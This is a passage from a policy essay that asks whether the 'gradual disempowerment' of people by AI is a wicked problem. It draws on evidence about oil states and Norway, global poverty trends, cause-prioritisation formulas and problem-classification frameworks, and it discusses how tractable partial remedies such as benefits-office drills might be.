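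Ozone depletion doesn't meet the strong reading. Chemists had to search widely for CFC substitutes, but governments were used to restricting dangerous chemicals. When the Montreal Protocol's negotiators wanted to limit trade with countries that didn't join, they could check the idea against existing trade rules.

Gradual disempowerment partly fits the sixth criterion. Hardly anyone would call it impermissible to make lobbyists declare their use of AI, or to run a benefits office without AI for a week. But there is no agreement on whether more powerful measures are permissible, such as banning AI from owning assets or halting its development. That could change if governments agreed on rules for AI, as they have on which weapons armies may use.

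### A difference that outweighs the similarities

Rittel and Webber use "essentially unique" to mean that a problem might resemble an earlier one in many ways and still differ in one respect that matters more than all the similarities. Planners therefore need "the art of not knowing too early which type of solution to apply". Any two problems might have a hidden difference, so on the strong reading a problem is unique only if such a difference actually makes methods from other problems unreliable.

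Ozone depletion was a new problem, but it doesn't meet the strong reading of uniqueness. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and the Montreal Protocol later extended the same basic approach to more uses and countries.

The closest precedent for gradual disempowerment is a state funded by oil revenue. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) explains how oil can keep a dictator in power. The government doesn't have to collect this money from citizens, so the ruler can keep taxes low and public spending high, and fewer people demand a say. The ruler also uses the money to buy the loyalty of the armed forces, who silence the people who still do. AI profits could be used in the same way.

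Whether oil has this effect is disputed. Countries with oil might be undemocratic for some other reason, such as a long history of weak institutions. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to rule this out by following each country over time, with data from as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil and other resources to hold back democracy.

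*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross think this gap opened because of a change in who got the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of large international companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments then seized control of the industry, mostly in the 1970s.

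Rittel and Webber warn about the kind of mistake a planner could have made in 1970 by concluding, from all the evidence up to then, that oil did not harm democracy. That conclusion would soon have been out of date because of a change the planner might not have thought important.

Splitting the data seems justified here, even though a convenient dividing date can rescue a hypothesis. The nationalisations are an independent reason to expect a change, and the result holds for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. Lall reached the same conclusion in 2017, using a statistical method that fills gaps in the data.

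The effect also seems to weaken when oil production falls. Andersen and colleagues studied 36 countries whose production had declined for at least ten years, and found that 33 of them were more democratic ten years after the peak. Some of this might have happened anyway, since democracy was spreading in many countries for part of the period. Compared with the general trend among these oil producers, their democracy scores rose by about nine points on a 100-point scale after 15 years, or about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980. But they remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

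### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

The evidence on oil supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that a state becomes less accountable when it doesn't need its citizens' money, but it is less useful for finding remedies. AI doesn't run down as oil fields do, so people can't expect the state to need their taxes again. A ruler with oil money also still has to hire soldiers, who might change sides, while a ruler with automated forces might not face that risk.

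The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare two oil states that had similar resource income per person and were very poor in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Oman was therefore closer to relative disempowerment, and Equatorial Guinea to absolute disempowerment. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. If automated forces could put down any revolt, rulers would lose this reason to share.

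Some differences between oil and AI are more encouraging. Companies can build cheaper rivals to an AI system, which they can't do with an oil field. Competition might therefore keep AI profits too low to fund a state, though workers could still lose their jobs. A country that buys all its AI from foreign companies might resemble an oil producer of the 1960s, whose government received little of the profits. Such a government would still need other revenue.

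Norway is the best-known example of a democracy that got rich from oil and stayed democratic. Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku* (2026) puts Norway's oil fund at almost 23 trillion kroner, or about four million per inhabitant. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) attributes Norway's success partly to timing. The country already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when oil production began in the 1970s, so no small group could easily grab the money. It also had a strong labour movement, which had pushed for a political system that spread the benefits of natural resources widely. That movement had grown along with industries that needed workers.

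But Norway has continued to depend on its people's work. Mehlum and colleagues report that the share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65 per cent in 1970 to 80 per cent in 2006. Even today the oil fund covers only roughly a fifth of government spending, and most of the rest comes from taxes on an economy in which Norwegians work. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) puts this year's spending from the fund at 12.6 per cent of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and gas. Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* puts total government spending in 2025 at 61 per cent of the mainland economy.

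Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive a huge income from oil, but we can't conclude that a democracy would also survive if AI did most of its citizens' work. The lesson about timing is useful even so, because other countries could strengthen their institutions now, while employers and governments still need people.

### Earlier machines and English landowners

Earlier automation may be a misleading precedent. Machines took over jobs such as weaving, and people eventually found other work at higher wages. But Kulveit and colleagues include a simple simulation, inspired by the work of Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. While wages were still rising, a planner would see the same pattern as in earlier waves of automation and might wrongly conclude that workers were safe.

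England's landed aristocrats are a precedent for losing influence without becoming poor. If landowners' income grows by 1 per cent a year while the economy grows by 3 per cent, after 70 years their income has doubled but their share of national income has fallen by about three-quarters. The same could happen to people who own houses or ordinary shares if AI companies grow much faster. However, the aristocrats lost influence to other people, who still needed laws and courts that protected human beings, whereas AI systems might not need such laws.

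### Has any society been in this position?

The argument for uniqueness is that no society has ever run without human participation. Novelty alone doesn't make a problem essentially unique, because every new technology is novel in some way. But this difference matters more than most, because a society that ran without people's participation would take away the implicit influence they have through it.

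Rittel and Webber worried about differences that planners fail to notice, but planners already know about this one. For each precedent, they can ask whether the remedy worked because somebody needed people. Oman's public services seem to depend on the threat of revolt, so they are a poor model for a state with automated forces. Publishing a government's accounts is more promising to borrow, because an auditor can find missing money even if the state doesn't need workers. But somebody still has to be able to act on the findings.

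Gradual disempowerment therefore partly fits the seventh criterion. While the economy and the state still need people, planners can learn a lot from oil states and from Norway, so the strong reading doesn't hold. It holds for the later problem of how people could keep their influence once nobody needed them, because none of these precedents includes a remedy that has worked under those conditions. The result for the fifth criterion splits at about the same point, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence of wickedness. The verdict would change if historians found a group that had kept its influence for generations although nobody needed it or its allies.

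## What the fit means for tractability

Gradual disempowerment meets enough of the criteria, at least in part, that it isn't unreasonable to call it wicked. Somebody deciding where to put time or money might then reason like this:

1. Gradual disempowerment is a wicked problem.
2. Nobody can solve a wicked problem.
3. If nobody can solve a problem, extra effort on it is wasted.
4. So extra effort on gradual disempowerment is wasted.

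*Beyond ‘wicked problems’* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists paralysis among the risks of putting a policy problem in the wrong category. The word "wicked" could plausibly cause such paralysis.

The first step is only partly true, since several of the strong readings hold only for relative disempowerment or only for its late stage. The second step comes straight from Rittel and Webber. But the argument would fail even if both were completely true, because the third step assumes that the only possible results are a full solution and no progress. Tractability is about how much progress additional effort produces, and effort can produce progress on a problem that will never be fully solved.

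Rittel and Webber allow for progress on wicked problems. They say these problems have no stopping rule because additional effort might improve the chances of finding a better solution. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, argue that calling for such problems to be "solved" sets an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard. They would judge a policy by whether it improves the problem or helps people manage it better.

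Tame problems aren't always tractable either. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

### Progress on poverty

Nobody has solved poverty, one of Rittel and Webber's own examples, but extreme poverty has fallen a long way. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for price differences between countries. By that standard, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*, about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990 and 811 million are in 2026. Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank, gives the 1990 figure as 43 per cent of the world's population, and the World Bank (2026) projects 9.8 per cent for this year. Anyone who accepted the pessimistic argument in 1990 would have given up on reducing extreme poverty just before the number of extremely poor people fell by nearly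 1.5 billion.

This happened without a definitive formulation of poverty, or even a fixed poverty line. When the World Bank (2025) raised its line from $2.15 to $3.00 and added new survey data, its count for 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, but the trend since 1990 looked much the same. Currency's *Has extreme poverty really plunged since the 1980s?* (2025) reports that some researchers dispute the trend, objecting that a single line ignores what it costs to meet basic needs in a particular place. If they are right, poverty is a weaker example.

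A falling headcount can also hide a lack of progress among people who are still poor. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* finds that people in extreme poverty consumed about $1.80 a day in 1990 and $1.95 in 2026, while the world average rose from $13 to $22. Progress can also stop, and the World Bank now expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than today unless growth picks up.

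The figures also don't measure what extra effort achieved. Most of the fall came from economic growth in East and South Asia. China alone went from about a billion extremely poor people in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* shows much more modest progress outside China and India. Governments chose some of the policies behind that growth, but few people would describe China's market reforms as an anti-poverty programme. Field experiments, such as the one that offered lentils for vaccinations, are better evidence of what additional spending can achieve.

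It would also be misleading to count only extreme poverty, which has collapsed. Rittel and Webber were writing about the United States, where the official poverty rate was about 11 per cent in 1973 and has been close to that in the 2020s. That measure leaves out food stamps and tax credits, so it misses some progress, but American poverty clearly hasn't collapsed as extreme poverty has. One wicked problem can be much more tractable than another, so the label is a poor basis for judging tractability.

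### The formula for comparing problems

People who compare causes often use a formula, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out. It estimates the good that one extra unit of resources would do, where a unit might be a dollar or a year of somebody's work:

good done per extra unit = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra unit)

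80,000 Hours calls the three terms scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability is the same thing as tractability.

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, the world spends 1 million dollars a year on it, and doubling the spending would prevent a tenth of the deaths. Solving 1 per cent of the problem would save 100 lives, and raising spending by 1 per cent would solve 0.1 per cent of the problem. An extra 10,000 dollars is a 1 per cent rise, so it would save 100 × 0.1 = 10 lives, or one life per 1,000 dollars.

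This works because "all of the problem" means 10,000 deaths. Wicked problems cause trouble for each term.

| Term | What it assumes | Criteria that disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | People agree on what the whole problem is and how good it would be to solve it | No definitive formulation (1); solutions are good or bad, not true or false (3) |
| Tractability | The problem has an end point, and planners can tell how much closer an intervention brings them | No stopping rule (2); no final test (4); one-shot operations (5); uniqueness (7) |
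| Neglectedness | We know which work counts as work on this problem | Symptom of another problem (8); many explanations (9) |

The remaining two criteria matter less here. An open-ended list of solutions makes tractability harder to estimate but doesn't lower it, since someone might still think of a very good one. The other criterion, that planners have no right to be wrong, affects who is willing to act more than what their action achieves.

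The lack of an end point is the biggest obstacle to estimating tractability. Nobody can say what a full solution to gradual disempowerment would be, so the idea of solving 10 per cent of it has no defined meaning. The pessimistic argument roughly amounts to treating this undefined share as zero, which is an easy mistake to make.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100, because each doubling of resources tends to solve about the same share of a problem. A problem ten times less tractable than an ordinary one would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the progress that one doubling makes on the ordinary problem, and problems that hard are already unusual. But the argument makes an exception for problems with no feasible plan of attack, and gradual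 disempowerment as a whole still seems to be one of them. Optimists would therefore be rash to apply the rule of thumb to the whole problem, though it might hold for parts of it, such as keeping a public office able to run without AI.

*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to mistakes in these rough estimates, shows how a vague boundary can inflate the result. Suppose a plan to vaccinate 100 people is reassessed after the problem is redefined to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The scale rises about 1,000 times. If you assume that tractability has fallen by a factor of 100 at most, the plan looks at least ten times better, although the money still goes to the same 100 people. "Keeping humanity in control of its future" is open to the same error because it puts benefits offices and the fate of civilisation in one category.

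The boundary also has to be the same for every term. If you count the whole human future under scale, you can't count only the few researchers who use the words "gradual disempowerment" under neglectedness. Trade unions, competition authorities and electoral reformers also work to preserve people's influence, though most of them haven't heard of the hypothesis.

### Counting a gain instead of a share

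The share of the problem solved appears in the formula once as a denominator and once as a numerator, so it cancels out. A planner can therefore replace it with any measurable gain and multiply the good done per unit of gain by the gain per unit of resources.

Suppose a government has 200 benefits offices, and each must hold a yearly drill in which it pays benefits for a week without its AI. The government picks 100 offices at random and spends 3 million on training their staff. Afterwards, 45 of the trained offices pass the drill, compared with 15 of the others. Training therefore gets 30 more offices to pass, at a cost of 100,000 each. In a similar trial, spending 3 million on paper records gets 12 more offices to pass, at 250,000 each. Training is two and a half times as tractable as paper records, and this comparison doesn't require an estimate of what share of gradual disempowerment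 either one solves.

The figures also show why the cost of each additional office matters more than the average cost. A second course for the offices that failed might get only ten more of them to pass, at 300,000 each. At that point the government should switch to paper records.

Somebody still has to decide how much it is worth for an office to be able to manage without AI. A voter who says 50,000 should oppose both programmes, while a voter who says 500,000 should support both. They can still agree that the training is better value, so their dispute about values affects how much to spend but not which programme to fund first. It would affect both decisions if the government wanted to compare benefits offices with malaria nets.

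Rittel and Webber's objection that small steps may not add up also applies to measured gains. The government could double the number of offices that pass while its revenue came to depend almost entirely on AI profits. The estimate is also temporary, because the same 3 million might gain nothing once the experienced staff have left. The pessimistic argument makes a serious point that parts of gradual disempowerment may become intractable, but that would be a reason to spend earlier.

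### A profile instead of a label

If wickedness doesn't settle how tractable a problem is, a more detailed description might help. In *The Rise of 'Wicked Problems'* (2022), the Australian political scientist Brian Head proposes rating problems low, medium or high on three dimensions: complexity, uncertainty and the divergence of people's values. The most intractable problems score high on all three. Head thinks this is more realistic than sorting every problem into tame or wicked.

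Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco reviewed 25 earlier classifications and repeatedly found a distinction between system complexity and stakeholder divergence. Their framework, published in *Policy and Society* in June 2026, uses these as its two dimensions. System complexity depends on how many parts a problem has and how they interact. Stakeholder divergence is how far the people involved differ in values, knowledge and power. *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), a summary from ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, illustrates the four resulting types with the pandemic. Delivering food to vulnerable people was a "tame complexity". Allocating hospital resources was a complex analytical problem, because the goal was clear but the system was intricate. Remote-work rules were a social dilemma, because people disagreed about something fairly simple.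 The pandemic's effect on mental health was a "complex societal problem", because it was difficult in both ways.

Gradual disempowerment as a whole belongs in that last group, but some of its parts don't.

| Part of the problem | System complexity | Stakeholder divergence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping one benefits office able to run without its AI | Low | Low | Tame complexity |
| Making sure everyone can still afford food and housing | High | Fairly low | Complex analytical problem |
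| Deciding whether AI may sentence criminals | Fairly low | High | Social dilemma |
| Keeping people's influence over the economy, culture and the state | High | High | Complex societal problem |

TNO calls the result of such an analysis "a fingerprint, not a label". It is more useful than a yes or no because the types call for different work. Economic models and experiments are a sensible way to study whether people will be able to afford housing, but models can't settle whether a machine should send people to prison. People have to argue about that and then vote.

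The framework fits gradual disempowerment badly in two respects. First, it puts knowledge under stakeholder divergence, as something people differ about, but everyone may be equally ignorant about gradual disempowerment. Head's separate dimension for uncertainty handles this better. Second, the framework assumes that a problem gets easier as divergence falls. This is usually true, but if AI shaped what people read and believed, they might come to agree about AI's role because critics had lost their audience. A planner who saw divergence falling would therefore need to find out why.

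### Partial answers

In *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe argue that a problem is difficult because of the political distance between the people dealing with it, meaning their differences in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. They reject the idea that some problems are wicked by nature. On their account, a problem becomes very difficult only when the parties insist on keeping that distance, so that they can't reach even a partial answer. Practitioners get round this by closing some sub-questions so that they can act, and reopening others later.

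For example, a doctors' union wants doctors to make every diagnosis, and a finance ministry wants AI to make most of them. They won't settle that, but they might still agree that any patient can ask a doctor to review the AI's conclusion. The union likes the rule because it keeps doctors in practice, and the ministry likes it because it's cheaper than a strike. Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, stress that collective action needs enough support, not necessarily agreement. STOC's organisers did something similar when they required authors to explain their papers on video without first deciding how much of a paper a human has to write.

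This seems right about a lot of policy, and it's encouraging because governments know how to bargain. But political distance can't be the whole difficulty here. Even if every party in every country agreed that people must keep their influence, they still wouldn't know how to keep a state responsive to citizens whose work it no longer needed.

Head, in *Forty years of wicked problems literature*, doubts that anyone can fix a wicked problem by dividing it into small projects and putting the results back together. The basic income, for example, settles how people will live but makes it harder to settle who listens to them. So some partial answers are worse than none. One way to identify them is to ask whether people will be able to reopen the question later. The patient's right to a review passes this test because it keeps doctors who can diagnose, but a basic income that replaces wages without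 giving people any other leverage probably fails it.

The opposite approach, tackling everything at once, also has drawbacks. Daviter (2017), in *Coping, taming or solving*, points out that many writers say nobody can solve wicked problems, then recommend sweeping reforms that only make sense as an attempt to solve them. He cites studies of the US Department of Homeland Security, which the government created after the attacks of 2001 to bring its crisis agencies together. The focus on terrorism drew attention and staff away from other dangers and left the country less prepared for them. A ministry for human influence might make the same mistake by watching employment closely and neglecting the courts. Daviter concludes that no single strategy, whether coping with a problem, taming it or trying to solve it, is always best.

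### Planning as argument

Rittel and Webber are better known for criticism than for advice, but they did propose an alternative to the systems analysts' fixed sequence of steps. They suggested treating planning as an argument among the people involved, in which pictures of the problem and the solution emerge together.

Imagine a city that wants AI to allocate its public housing. Tenants object that the system will make mistakes, so the supplier produces figures showing that it makes fewer than the staff do. The tenants are still unhappy, and as they argue they realise they want somebody they can reason with when a decision goes against them. The city opens an appeals desk instead of running the accuracy audit it had planned. A survey at the start would not have revealed what the tenants wanted, because they only worked it out by responding to a proposal.

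Involving more people in decisions doesn't always improve the discussion. Daviter cites a study of Swedish wildlife management, where the government moved decisions to local bodies and brought in more of the people affected. The researchers found signs that the quality of discussion got worse. Argument also takes time, which matters more for a problem that may become harder to correct every year.

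Rittel and Webber's warning against taming a problem too early applies to the benefits offices. The pass rate on the drills is a tame substitute for human influence, and they would have thought it morally objectionable for a government to define influence that way. But they didn't object to calculation once somebody had made the most important decisions. A reasonable compromise is to start the drills now and keep debating what they should measure, perhaps through a citizens' panel that can replace the pass rate with something better. Waiting until everyone agrees on a measure would be the worse mistake, because the staff who could run the offices without AI will have left by then.

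### Would better AI make the problem easier?

In 2026 AI proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, but this gives little reason to hope that it could also solve gradual disempowerment. A conjecture is about as tame as a problem can be, because it has an exact statement and a computer can check a proof line by line. Nothing comparable could check a proposal for how much say a pensioner should have.

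Peter Levine's *can AI solve “wicked problems”?* helps separate what AI could do from what it couldn't. Levine, who teaches public policy, sees three sources of difficulty in Rittel and Webber's list: policy problems are hard to know enough about, they involve moral choices, and they raise the question of who has the right to decide.

AI could help a great deal with knowledge. Rittel and Webber thought the ideal planning system was out of reach partly because forecasting theory was inadequate and human intelligence insufficient. Better AI weakens both reasons. It might simulate how a tax on automated tasks would affect wages, or find interventions that nobody has thought of. But Rittel and Webber also argued that groups with different aims can't pursue a single one, and more intelligence doesn't remove that obstacle.

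When Levine asked ChatGPT whether AI could resolve wicked problems, it answered that AI can optimise for values but can't legitimately choose them. This isn't strong evidence because, as Levine points out, developers decide what their models refuse to do. He thinks AI could produce answers to value questions much as markets and legal systems do. He worries that people will accept these answers because they come instantly and cheaply, and because nobody can show that their own answers are better. People would then lose "the intrinsic value of being decision-makers".

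That would itself be a form of gradual disempowerment. A government that asked AI how much influence people should have, and did whatever it recommended, would give up some of that influence, even if the recommendation was wise. Somebody who cares only about welfare might not mind, but even they should ask whose values the AI was applying. Rittel and Webber wrote that the expert is also a player in a political game, who promotes a private vision of what is good. An AI adviser would have such a vision too, perhaps from its developer, its training data or the official who wrote its instructions.

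The best reply is that AI could be useful without making the choice itself, by informing the people who do or speaking for people who would otherwise go unheard. Head's book mentions that planners have begun to combine public discussion of future scenarios with AI techniques. Suppose 40,000 people comment on a draft law and officials have time to read 2,000 of the comments. An AI system could read and summarise them all. To check the summary, the officials compare it with 400 randomly chosen comments. If 20 of them make a point that the summary leaves out, it has probably missed something from about 2,000 people. That is a loss, but without the AI, officials would have left 38,000 comments unread. They could then ask for the missing points and publish both versions of the summary.

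An AI system that represents people is harder to check than one that informs them. If people had to approve each step taken by one of Kulveit and colleagues' AI delegates, approval fatigue would soon set in, but without that approval the delegate would be making the decisions. A delegate might work better for a tenants' association than for a single tenant, because the association could pay someone to review a sample of the delegate's negotiations and could dismiss the delegate if it gave in too easily.
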